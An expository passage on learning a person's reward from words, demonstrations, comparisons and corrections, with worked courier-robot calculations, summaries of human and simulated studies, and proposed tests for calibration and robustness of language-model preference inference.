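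A cruder remedy is to make each source count for less. In *LEGS-POMDP*, He, Tellex and Liu (2026) combine speech, pointing and vision for a robot that searches for objects, and raise each likelihood to an adjustable power before multiplying. With a power of ½ for each of two sources, two copies of the same evidence count as one, but two independent pieces also count for half as much. He, Tellex and Liu acknowledge that their model ignores the connection between pointing and words like "that". For estimates that may share information, *Behavior Generation for the Real World* recommends Covariance Intersection, a rule that similarly avoids double counting but discards some genuine evidence.

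### Separate likelihoods for different kinds of feedback

Robots have combined different kinds of physical evidence for some time. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the robot uses demonstrations to form an initial belief about the reward, then asks for comparisons to refine it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains one set of reward models on all three kinds of feedback. In *MAVRL* (2026), Baur, Metz and colleagues object that the influence of each kind of feedback in such systems depends on design choices, such as how often the training program samples it.

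MAVRL learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, each with its own likelihood. Demonstrations and comparisons use the noisy-choice formula. A rating depends on where the behaviour's reward, plus noise, falls among several thresholds. The probability that the person stops the robot increases with the reward it has recently given up.

A neural network takes a situation and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. During training, the program draws a reward from this distribution and calculates the log probability of each piece of feedback given that reward. It then adjusts the network to increase the sum of these log probabilities, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops also depend on the long-term value of each action, which a second network estimates.

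Because every term is a log probability, the designer doesn't have to decide how many ratings are worth one demonstration. But the designer still affects the weighting through each likelihood's noise settings, such as β for comparisons. Setting β too high gives comparisons too much influence. Baur and colleagues note that the system could infer these settings as well.

In a grid world with a cliff, the combined reward led to behaviour that scored 100, as good as training on the true reward. Averaging rewards trained separately on each kind of feedback scored 54.9. But the combined system had 385 pieces of feedback, more than any single kind provided. When the researchers limited the total to 64, all four kinds together scored 61.9 in this grid, while the best pair scored 99.1. When feedback is limited, spreading it over every available kind can therefore work worse than using fewer kinds.

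MAVRL doesn't include language. Baur and colleagues say that it can use any feedback with a likelihood, but adding language would require several parts that MAVRL lacks.

An instruction would need a set of alternatives and a link from words to behaviour, as in the formula of Jeon and colleagues. A description is harder, because MAVRL's reward network has no weight called "quiet". To score "Quiet streets are good", the program could compare the rewards the network gives to pairs of streets that differ only in how quiet they are. Because training works by small adjustments, the likelihood would have to change smoothly with the reward instead of being strictly true or false. The designer would also have to fit the noise settings to real speakers.

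Assuming that the different kinds of feedback are independent would also become a problem in practice. Baur and colleagues could safely assume this because they simulated all their feedback and generated each kind separately from the true reward. But when a person talks about a route while demonstrating it, the words and the demonstration are not independent evidence.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, combine a proper likelihood for words with one for actions. Their model infers which of four gems behind locked doors a person and a robot are working together to reach. For each gem, it plans the best joint route and picks out the steps in which the robot has to help, such as handing over a key. A version of GPT-3 then gives the probability that someone would express those steps in the words the person used.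 The model multiplies this by the probability of every observed move. The observed moves count only once, because the language model's prompt contains the steps planned for each gem and not the moves the pair made.

The model also treats silence as evidence, because a person who needs a key will probably ask for it. Across 20 scenarios, its inferences correlated at 0.96 with those of human observers. Instructions narrowed down the goal quickly, and later moves resolved the remaining uncertainty. However, Ying and colleagues infer which of four gems a team wants, and a list of reward weights has far more possible values.

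### When words and actions contradict each other

One of QuickLAP's participants told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. In the earlier example, this would make ΔΦ −0.5 while μ stayed at 1. The weight on distance would still rise by 0.86 if the sentence were precise, but it would fall by 0.2 if the sentence were vague, because the steering would then outweigh the words. The words and the steering cancel exactly when σ² is 2. Abi Nader and colleagues report that their confidence weighting prevented a wrong update in the participant's case, but they did not measure how the system handles contradictions in general.

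Confidence is an old way to settle such conflicts. *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used it for a simulated table-cleaning robot when its speech and gesture recognisers disagreed. But a recogniser's confidence measures how clearly it identified the word or gesture, so it can be high even when the person said the wrong thing.

Conflicting evidence can be worse than none. The search robot of He and colleagues found the right object in 89% of simulated trials when speech and pointing agreed, 48% without any human input, and 2% when speech and pointing conflicted. The robot infers an object's location rather than a reward, but it multiplies likelihoods in the same way.

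The courier example shows how multiplication goes wrong. Suppose the customer says "Take route A, not B", then reroutes the robot from A to B, and the robot assumes the customer is very reliable (β = 10). If the customer preferred either route, one of these actions would be a serious mistake, which such a customer almost never makes. Only weights that value quietness and shortness equally explain both actions, so the robot gives them a probability of more than 99.9%, although neither action suggested indifference. With β = 1, that probability is 43%, compared with 33% before any evidence.

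Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) analyse this problem in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, using the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have praised toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in. Either way, at least one of the likelihoods is wrong, and they argue that the system should become less certain. For the courier, a simple way to do this is to allow a 20% chance that each piece of evidence has nothing to do with the weights. Even with β = 10, the probability of indifference then falls to 58%, leaving 21% for a preference in each direction.

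Averaging the two rewards does not solve the problem. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. She can pay $1 for a nine-hour flight, $2 for five hours, $6 for two or $9 for one. Her words give weights of −1 on price and −9 on time, while her past purchases give −9 on price and −1 on time. The average, −5 on each, selects the $2 flight, which neither her words nor her purchases favour. If the assistant models both sources with Gaussian noise, it is as certain of this average as it would be if they had agreed perfectly. The researchers would instead have the assistant consider weights that favour any of the four flights, and check with Alice before booking.

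Combining several kinds of feedback can limit the harm from a bad one, unless the bad one outweighs the rest. Baur and colleagues corrupted one kind of feedback at a time without giving the model any sign of it. In two grid worlds, the combined system kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. When the demonstration was corrupted, it kept only 38% in one grid and 50% in the other. Each grid had just one demonstration, but the model treated it as coming from a near-perfect expert. A language model that assigns high confidence to a wrong interpretation could do similar damage.

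Krasheninnikov and colleagues also propose a method that combines behaviour instead of weights. It simulates paths that pursue one reward or the other, mixed in random proportions, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions produces a distribution of rewards. They prove that acting on any of these rewards is no worse, by the person's true reward, than acting on the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest because both originals may be poor. They tested the method only in a toy kitchen environment.

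In that kitchen, one reward favoured cake and the other toast, and both recipes began with dough. The robot was supposed to make the dough and then stop, because the next step would use it up. The new method was among the best at keeping either reward from dominating the other, though the robot sometimes did nothing. Similarly, the courier could load the parcel and drive to the junction where routes A and B separate, which is useful whichever route the customer wants.

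## How much language tells compared with demonstrations and comparisons

A designer who can combine words, corrections and choices still has to decide which of them to ask people for. One way to compare them is by how much uncertainty about the reward each one removes. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

The sum runs over the candidate rewards. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The courier robot starts with nine equally likely reward functions, so its entropy is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The information gain from a piece of evidence is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

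### Bits in the courier example

If the customer says "Take route A" and the robot treats this as a noisy choice among three routes with β = 1, the entropy falls to 2.96 bits, a gain of 0.21 bits. Watching the customer walk route A gives the same gain, because the demonstration has the same likelihood. If the customer only chooses A over B, the gain is 0.18 bits.

If the robot treats "Quiet streets are good" as certain, three equally likely reward functions remain, a gain of 1.58 bits. If it allows for one error in nine, the probabilities of the three possible values of the quiet weight become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the gain falls to 0.66 bits.

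| Evidence | β = 1, or 25% errors | β = 3, or 11% errors | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take route A", or walking it | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Choosing A over B | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| "Quiet streets are good" | 0.21 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

Noise is measured by β for the instruction and the comparison but by an error rate for the description, so the noise levels within a column are not strictly equivalent. The table does show that the ranking depends on the assumed noise. An instruction with β = 3 gives more information than a description with 11% errors, but less than half as much as a description that the robot takes as certain. A team can't tell which source is more informative for its own users until it has fitted both noise levels to them.

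A large gain doesn't always mean the robot has learned something true, because entropy falls just as far when it becomes sure of something false. If the customer said "Quiet streets are bad" and the robot misheard the last word, the strict reading would still yield 1.58 bits. Useful evidence can also raise the entropy. If the customer says that quiet streets are good and later that they are bad, the second remark raises the entropy by 0.34 bits at an 11% error rate, and the robot is right to be less sure.

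The total also doesn't show which weight the information concerns. Of the instruction's 0.21 bits, about 0.17 concern quiet and 0.04 concern length. The description gives no information about length. The comparison gives about 0.08 bits on each weight. Its total is the lowest in the first column, but it gives twice as much information as the instruction about length, the weight that matters when roadworks close route A.

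Before the customer answers, a robot can only calculate the expected gain, which averages over the possible answers. Merker and colleagues use this quantity to choose which two movements to show a person. It cannot exceed one bit for a choice between two options, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives this limit as a main weakness of comparisons. In the courier example, the expected gain is only 0.67 bits even if the customer never makes a mistake, because three of the nine possible customers like A and B equally and pick at random.

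Sentences have no such limit, because a person can say far more than two things. In the mushroom study, a description such as "blue, −2" ruled out all but a fifth of the possible rewards, a gain of 2.32 bits. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) considers agents that learn by trial and error. For these agents, learning from verbal feedback is no harder than learning from numerical rewards if the feedback distinguishes between hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. It can be easier if the feedback also reveals something about the best action. The theory assumes that the agent can interpret the feedback correctly, and it compares language with reward scores, not with demonstrations or choices.

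### Showing and telling between people

These calculations assume the robot knows how to interpret each kind of evidence. Experiments with human learners test how well language and demonstrations work when the learner has no formula for interpreting them.

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired teachers and learners in a game much like the earlier collecting game. Each object was worth +1 or −1, depending on its colour, its shape and whether it was solid or hollow. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent a chat message or replayed the level while the learner watched. At the end, the researchers asked the learner for the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

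The rules for which objects were good had three levels of complexity. The simplest rules depended on a single feature, such as all blue objects being good. Under a harder rule, solid pink objects and hollow blue ones were good. Across the 416 people analyzed, people learned the rules better from language overall, and the advantage grew with complexity. The fitted regression implies that language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules and about 3.6 for the hardest.

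Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, though the effect was statistically weak. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and miss that colour matters too. This could happen because a few examples usually fit both a simple rule and a complicated one, and people prefer the simple one.

A second experiment, with 568 people, tested why language did better. Half of the teachers could not see colour, shape or fill, only where each object was and what it was worth. They could not say "pink triangles are good", so they described objects by position, such as which ones in the top left corner were negative. They wrote more than the other chat teachers, but their learners understood less. Even with the simplest rules, these pairs scored worse than pairs who used demonstrations.

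Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations, because teachers didn't need to know the rule to show it. Three quarters of demonstrations achieved the highest possible score for the level. At the intermediate level, teachers who gave demonstrations found the task easy but their learners found it hard, which suggests that demonstrations leave most of the inference to the learner.

An earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), found the same weakness in language. It used graded values from −10 to 10, with pink circles worth the most for half of the players and yellow circles for the rest. The table gives the learners' average final scores.

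| Teaching by | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone with no teacher also averaged 59, so chat did not help on average when teacher and learner saw different features. When they saw the same features, learners taught by chat scored about the same as those taught by demonstration. Learners still learned different things from the two methods. The researchers estimated each learner's weights on 19 features, including single colours, single shapes and combinations of the two. They inferred these weights from the objects the learner chose, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. Learners who had watched demonstrations put more weight on circles of any colour. Only learners who had received chat messages from a teacher with the full view correctly weighted the most valuable combination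 of colour and shape.

A customer who wants a courier robot to take quiet streets only at night has this kind of combined preference. From a few demonstrated routes, the robot could easily infer, wrongly, that the customer always wants quiet streets. One sentence could teach it the condition, provided it has a feature for quiet at night.

### How far these results apply to reward learning

Language did badly in the experiments when the teacher could not refer to what the learner saw, and a robot has the same problem when its feature list has no entry for what a person is talking about. But the experiments hid features from the teacher, whereas in the courier example the customer usually sees the cobbles and the robot lacks a feature for them. A demonstration may then be less useful than these results suggest, because the robot can copy the route but has no weight that explains it.

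The 2023 rules also sorted objects into good and bad, so the learner never had to weigh one good thing against another. Descriptions suit such rules unusually well, but they seldom resolve the trade-offs involved in preferences over routes. The learners were people with a lifetime of practice at both language and imitation, whereas a robot may be much better at one than the other.

Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) come closer to reward learning in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*. They trained pairs of neural networks on a task with a linear reward, where each object's value was the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. The teacher network knew the weights and could send either a ten-symbol message, in a code the two networks invented during training, or two examples of the best choice among three objects.

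With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better than messages on sets of weights the networks had not been trained on. With four or more of each, messages worked better, and their lead grew with the number of colours and shapes. At six of each, there are 7,140 possible sets of three objects, so two examples cover very few of them, but a message can still convey which colours are good. The researchers found the same pattern with messages and demonstrations of other lengths.

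The researchers then trained the teacher on fewer sets of weights. With only 5% of the possible sets, students who learned from demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who learned from messages stayed well above it. In the one training run they examined closely, the message teacher used only two different messages. Two messages could not have specified exact weights, so they must have grouped many sets of weights together, roughly as "red and blue are good" would.

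The networks started without a shared language, so the advantage of messages for hard tasks does not depend on the conventions that people bring to a conversation. However, the student interpreted each message as the teacher used it because the two networks had learned their code together over 128,000 games, and a courier has no such training with each new customer.

Two results from systems that learn rewards from people are consistent with this. In FlightPref, wording helped most in the early rounds. QuickLAP's language-only version did worse than the full system only with non-expert drivers.

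### Adding a reason to a choice

A person who has just compared two options can usually say why they chose one of them. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, built this into a system that learns how someone wants a car to drive. It shows two drives, asks which is better, and then asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. They model the second answer as another noisy choice:

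P(f | w) = exp(β w_f |Δ_f|) / Σ exp(β w_i |Δ_i|)

Here Δ_f is the difference between the two drives on feature *f*. People are more likely to name a feature if they care about it and the drives differ on it. The formula uses the signed weight, so it would seldom predict that someone names a feature they dislike, even if that feature decided their choice. Replacing the weight with its absolute value would correct this, as would measuring how far each feature favours the chosen option.

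Basu and colleagues treat the choice and the reason as independent given the reward, but mention that the reason could depend on the choice instead. We can try a version of this with the courier. Suppose the customer says "Route A, because it's quiet". Quiet counts in A's favour by w(quiet), and length counts in its favour by −w(short), because A is the longer route. With β = 1, the probability that the customer names quiet as the reason is

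exp(w(quiet)) / (exp(w(quiet)) + exp(−w(short)))

| Evidence | Information gain | Quiet is +1 | Average weight on short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.18 bits | 0.47 | −0.27 |
| A over B, because it's quiet | 0.35 bits | 0.63 | 0 |

The reason doubles the information gain. It also keeps the learner from inferring that the customer dislikes short routes, which would have led it to send tomorrow's parcel by route C.

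Basu and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in simulation, with seven driving features, 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions for each. Asking for the feature led to more accurate weights and to driving that lost less reward in new situations. People in a later study preferred the car that had learned from both answers, and they also preferred training it.

In a small pilot study, the researchers fitted β to people's choices and were surprised to find that it averaged 1.6 when they asked only for a choice, but 5.65 when they also asked for the feature. For two drives whose rewards differ by one unit, a person with the first value would pick the better drive 83% of the time, and a person with the second would pick it more than 99% of the time. There are two possible explanations, which the pilot can't separate. Thinking about reasons may make people more careful, and participants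 reported that it helped. The system also chose different pairs of drives when it planned to ask for a reason, and those pairs differed on fewer features, so they were probably easier to judge.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng and colleagues assume, as in their flight-booking test, that a person's preference between two mushrooms would stay the same if the values of any unmentioned feature were swapped. When the person mentions one of six features, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons. To limit the risk of misreading silence, they swap only values that appear in the pair, which treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only to that choice.

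In simulations that varied the number of relevant features from one to all six, the method's lead over plain comparisons was largest when few features were relevant. A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, found the same pattern. People who gave reasons as well as choices did not take significantly longer than people who only chose, and were no more frustrated. People who had to state a preference on every feature, without giving reasons, took longer and found it more frustrating. This is a little odd, because the group who gave reasons also had to answer the feature questions. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort.

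Reasons are most valuable when two features always occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a robot arm that is shown a large red box and a small blue one in every comparison. The person always prefers the large box, but a reward based on colour fits those choices just as well. More comparisons of the same kind would not show whether the person cares about size or colour, whereas the reason "because it's larger" would.

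The paper's method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the stated reason into a direction in the space where a neural network represents behaviour. It splits each behaviour into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training pushes the network to explain the person's choice using the first part. The stricter of two versions also pushes it to give both options' remainders the same score. A network that relied on colour would break this rule, because colour would make those scores differ.

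The researchers trained on two tasks at once and then swapped the colours. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a reward learned from comparisons alone ranked 60% of new pairs correctly, and one learned from comparisons with reasons ranked 82% correctly. With camera images as input, the scores were 17% and 71%. The 17% score is much worse than guessing, which means the network had mostly learned the colour.

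The method still ranked 78% of pairs correctly when only a quarter of the training comparisons came with a reason, so a company could ask for reasons occasionally instead of every time. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised its accuracy with reasons to 91% but barely helped the methods it was compared with. However, the experiments used computer-generated reasons that always named the true cause, and real customers will sometimes give reasons that sound good but are wrong.

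### What each kind of feedback can establish in the end

How much can be learned from one answer does not determine how much can be learned from a thousand. Larian and colleagues evaluate demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by which reward weights remain possible after each. They assume a teacher who knows the true weights and never makes a mistake, and they do not include language.

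With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible reward weights. A demonstration shows the best action at each step, so it rules out all the alternatives there. A comparison, correction or stop adds only one inequality on the weights. Comparisons came close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 questions, while corrections and stops levelled off with much larger regions.

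With unlimited feedback the order changes, and comparisons provably reveal the most about the reward. A demonstration shows only that the best behaviour beats the rest, which a set of comparisons could also show. Comparisons can also rank two poor options, which a demonstration of the best behaviour cannot do. That ranking matters when the best option is unavailable. If the customer always walks route A, the robot may never learn whether they prefer B or C.

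The same paper proves that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward undetermined. Suppose a town has only routes A and B, and the choice between them depends on w(quiet) − w(short). A customer with weights (+1, 0) and one with weights (0, −1) will always make the same choice, although the first likes quiet and the second dislikes short routes. In a second town with routes A and C, the choice depends only on quiet, and the two customers would differ. In general, a second environment helps if its options differ in ways that the first environment's options do not.

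Larian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that first picks the most informative environments and then picks the feedback within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid world, each with 50 layouts, ten of which they kept for testing. The learned rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour on the test layouts, whereas the same amount of feedback spread at random led to clearly suboptimal behaviour. On average, the algorithm used about five layouts for demonstrations, seven for comparisons or corrections, and nine for stops.

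Stops did well only in the grids with lava, where randomly chosen stops gave more information about the reward weights than randomly chosen comparisons, because people press stop just before something goes badly wrong. Most random pairs of paths did not differ in whether they touched the lava, so comparing them gave no information about the lava weight, which mattered most.

A description could provide some of the information that the second town provides. "Quiet streets are good" is true of the customer with weights (+1, 0) and false of the one with (0, −1), so it distinguishes them even in a town that has only routes A and B. But the person must know what they would want in a situation they may not have faced, and the robot must link the words to the right feature. Learning from a choice the person actually makes requires neither assumption.

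### Time and effort

Counting pieces of feedback treats a long demonstration and a quick tap as equal. Baur and colleagues allotted one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops in their grid worlds. Such budgets reflect how easily people give each kind of feedback, but they don't provide a common measure of the effort involved.

The person's time is a better unit of comparison. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) measures how much the probability that a model assigns to a person's true answers on new questions improves after each minute of the person's time, excluding time spent waiting for the model. The same measure would work for typed instructions, demonstrations and comparisons.

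In the courier example, "Quiet streets are good" yields 0.66 bits with 11% errors. The sentence can take nearly four times as long as a comparison with β = 1 and still provide more information per minute, but only about 1.2 times as long as a comparison with β = 3. A sentence can also be faster than a comparison. The people who taught Yang and colleagues' robot arm typed a remark faster than they chose between two movements.

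Answering comparisons takes less physical effort than giving demonstrations, but there is no good evidence that it takes less mental effort. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from 12 people who answered comparisons with ratings from 12 others who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, which was not a significant difference. Without physical demand, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7.

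People are also poor judges of how much they have told a system. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), users felt that a language model's pairwise questions had covered their preferences well. After seeing the test examples, their opinion of those questions fell sharply compared with the other methods, and the questions had not led to more accurate predictions. Designers should therefore measure accuracy on new choices and not rely on whether users feel understood.

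No study yet seems to have had the same people teach in all of these ways and compared the results per minute. The table below combines the experiments with the courier calculations, and its last column is partly judgement.

| Source | What it pins down well | What it leaves open | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The best of the options the person had in mind | Why it was best | A short sentence |
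| Description | The direction of a named weight, even if local options never reveal it | Trade-offs, and features the person did not name | A sentence, and knowing what they want in general |
| Praise or criticism | Whether the behaviour was better or worse than expected | Which feature was responsible | A word or two, after watching |
| Demonstration | Many choices at once, including trade-offs | How the rejected options rank, and which of two linked features mattered | Skill, time and often physical effort |
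| Comparison | Which of two options is better, even if both are poor | The reason for the choice | Studying two options, many times over |
| Comparison with a reason | Which difference decided the choice | The exact size of the weight | A few more words |
| Physical correction | A better version of what the machine is doing now | Which of the resulting changes the person intended | Attention and a quick reaction |
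| Emergency stop | That the next part of the behaviour is bad | Nearly everything away from that path | One press, but constant watching |

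## Testing the inferred reward and deciding when to ask

Before the courier robot acts on the weights it has inferred, someone should check whether those weights are good enough. Researchers mostly use four measures: how far the inferred weights are from the true ones, how often choices based on them are right in new situations, how much reward the wrong choices lose, and what the person thinks of the result. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

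### What each measure shows and hides

Lin and colleagues report the distance between the inferred and true weights alongside held-out accuracy because measuring it doesn't require test situations. They square the error in each weight, add up the squares and take the square root. But this distance doesn't show whether an error affects any decision, as two cases from the courier example illustrate.

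| True weights (quiet, short) | Inferred weights | Distance | Choice between A and B | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.9) | 0.80 | Right | 0 |
| (1, 0.95) | (0.95, 1) | 0.07 | Wrong | 0.05 |

In the first case, the robot badly overestimates how much the customer values short routes. But both sets of weights rank A above B and B above C, so the robot always chooses correctly among the three. In the second case, the weights are almost perfect, but the small error makes the robot choose B instead of A.

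Accuracy on new choices measures what the robot does, but it depends on which choices the tester includes. Suppose a new path opens that is short and half as quiet as A, with features (0.5, 1). The robot in the first case would take this path, although the customer values it at only 0.6 and A at 1. A test using only the three old routes would miss this error.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Regret is the reward lost through wrong picks, so it weights each mistake by its size. In the second case the regret is only 0.05, and the customer would hardly notice.

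Accuracy and regret can disagree in practice too. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, combined a person's instructions with their choices between pairs of behaviours. In a simulated household task, they compared this with B-REX, an earlier method that learns only from choices. After five answers, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy on new pairs | Extra cost of the robot's behaviour |
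|---|---|---|
| B-REX | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 3.90 |
| MAPLE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| MAPLE with Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The extra cost is a form of regret. With GPT-4o-mini, MAPLE was as accurate as B-REX but behaved far worse, because the language model inferred badly wrong weights for some instructions.

Researchers can calculate these three measures only if they know the true weights, so they usually assign preferences to people or use simulated people. A person can judge the robot's behaviour without anyone knowing the true weights, and that judgement can reveal a problem with something the robot doesn't measure, such as cobbles. But people can judge only what they have seen. The drivers in the study by Abi Nader and colleagues rated the car after watching it perform what it had learned, so their ratings are little evidence of how it would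 behave on other roads. A team should therefore collect ratings and also test the system on new choices.

Mahmud and colleagues also measured the angle between the inferred and true weights. Instructions largely determined this angle, and further choices hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that choices mainly help set the size of the weights. With a linear reward, that size doesn't change any decisions, only how confident the predictions are.

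### Checking the system's confidence

A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the preferences to which it gives 80%, 80% should turn out to be real. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) defines for predicted choices. The tester sorts predictions into groups with similar probabilities and calculates

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |share right in group m − average probability in group m|

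where *nₘ* is the number of predictions in group *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose the courier makes 60 predictions at 90% and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It makes another 40 at 60% and gets 22 right, which is 55%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A system can have a low calibration error and still be useless. An assistant that always gives each of three flights a probability of 1/3 is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. Small samples can also make the measured error unreliable. Over 20 predictions made at 80%, a perfectly calibrated system's accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 points over 100 predictions.

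When the probabilities come from a language model, the team can get them by prompting it for a number or by reading the probability it assigns to each possible answer. The team should record each probability before the customer chooses, then compare it with the choice. To test probabilities about the weights themselves, such as an 80% chance that a customer likes quiet streets, the team needs testers with known preferences.

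Recent measurements give little reason to trust a language model's token probabilities as confidence estimates without testing them. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) used language models to predict which Luxembourgish comments people would like. The model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 3 billion, but its calibration was worse. Training on the task substantially reduced the calibration error.

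The flight-booking task allows a stricter test, because the model's uncertainty can be compared with that of an ideal Bayesian assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models put more probability on their chosen flight than the ideal assistant did. The version trained to imitate the assistant was better at recognising hard choices. Its uncertainty correlated with the assistant's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the version trained on travellers' true choices.

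*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested confidence in a related task by asking a language model which of two answers was better, for 490 pairs. Where the probabilities the model stated averaged 88%, its preferred answer won 76% of the time. Where the probabilities read from the model's output averaged 98%, its preferred answer won only 61% of the time. Asking the model for a number therefore worked better, but neither method was reliable.

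In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), models' average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 across twelve test conditions, while the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. The test covers facts rather than taste, but it shows that a model's stated confidence may hardly change when its accuracy does.

Calibration can also worsen during a conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models' probabilities moved far from the exact Bayesian answer after only a few observations, unless the models reasoned before answering. Its tasks did not involve preferences, but a team should still test calibration both after the first remark and after several.

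Simple corrections often help. In the courier example, 90% means odds of 9 to 1, but the robot's record of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Halving the logarithm of the odds turns 90% into 75% and 60% into 55%, removing the whole error. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fitted a single scaling factor of this kind for each of several language-model judges, and most were then approximately calibrated to human choices. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) applied a more flexible correction to a method that combines several judges, reducing the method's calibration error from 0.26 to 0.015.

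Rescaling the stated probabilities can't help if a higher probability doesn't mean a better chance of being right. In the test with 490 pairs, answers with an average stated probability of 69% won less often than those averaging 43%.

QuickLAP needs a slightly different check because it uses confidence to estimate how far a proposed weight change is likely to be from the right one. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that this confidence is reasonably calibrated and leave formal tests to future work. With the settings used earlier, a confidence of 0.76 implies a standard deviation of 0.32. If the model is well calibrated, about 68% of the changes it proposes with that confidence should be within 0.32 of the right value.

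### Six tests, in order

The first five tests need only a set of written remarks and can run before any customer uses the system.

1. Paraphrase the utterance. "Quiet streets are good" and "I like a peaceful route" should produce nearly the same weights. If they don't, the system is reacting to particular words. A vaguer version, such as "somewhere nice", should lower its confidence. The tester should also reverse the meaning, because a system that ignores the sentence would pass a test that used only paraphrases. Stable confidence isn't enough either. On factual questions, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that some models' stated confidence scored 0.98 out of 1 for robustness to changes in the prompt, but had a calibration error of 0.59.

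2. Remove the scene. Without a description of the road, "avoid the obstacle" should leave the system unsure which feature the driver means. If it still confidently raises the weight on cones, it is relying on a habit or on examples in its prompt. "Avoid the cones" should change much less. If it changes a lot, the system is taking its answer mainly from the scene and not from the words.

3. Swap the options. If the system prefers route A when A comes first, it should still prefer A when it comes second. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) asks about each pair four times, using both orders and both ways of assigning the labels A and B, and averages the log odds. If a model gives A 90% in one order and 60% in the other, the average is 79%. The tester should also record the difference, because the average hides how strongly position affects the model. Changing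 the order of earlier evidence is another useful check. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no significant effect of this on their trained models.

4. Mention a feature that is not on the list. After "avoid the cobbles", a courier with no feature for cobbles should leave its weights alone and report that it can't represent the request. If it raises the weight on quiet, it is forcing a match. The test should include ordinary remarks too, since a system that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

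5. Give contradictory statements. If a customer praises quiet streets and then criticises them without explanation, the system should become less certain. If the customer says "I've changed my mind", it should adopt the new preference. A system that fails either test may keep acting on a preference that no longer holds.

6. Test with real users as well as simulated ones. This reveals indirect phrasing, inconsistent preferences and features nobody thought to include. Only the study with non-expert drivers exposed the weakness of QuickLAP's language-only version.

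The contradiction test is difficult even for recent models. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on conversations in which a preference was settled, uncertain or revised. The researchers judged which responses were acceptable from people's choices between replies. The models responded acceptably in 83% of settled cases, but only 37% of uncertain cases and 48% of revised ones. Their most common error was acting on the old preference.

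The same models did much better when they only had to choose from four replies, picking an acceptable one in 82% of uncertain cases and 84% of revised ones, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed most of the problem. Models that were told which strategy to use, such as confirming the preference, followed it 95% of the time. This suggests having a separate program decide whether to ask and using the language model only to word the question.

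Success with real users also has to be measured differently, because nobody knows their true weights. The team can hold back some of the users' choices and test whether the system predicts them. It should show some pairs twice, since people's inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. If users repeat their choice 82% of the time, and their mistakes are random and equally likely on every pair, they pick their preferred option 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Even a perfect model of their preferences would then predict only 90% of their choices.

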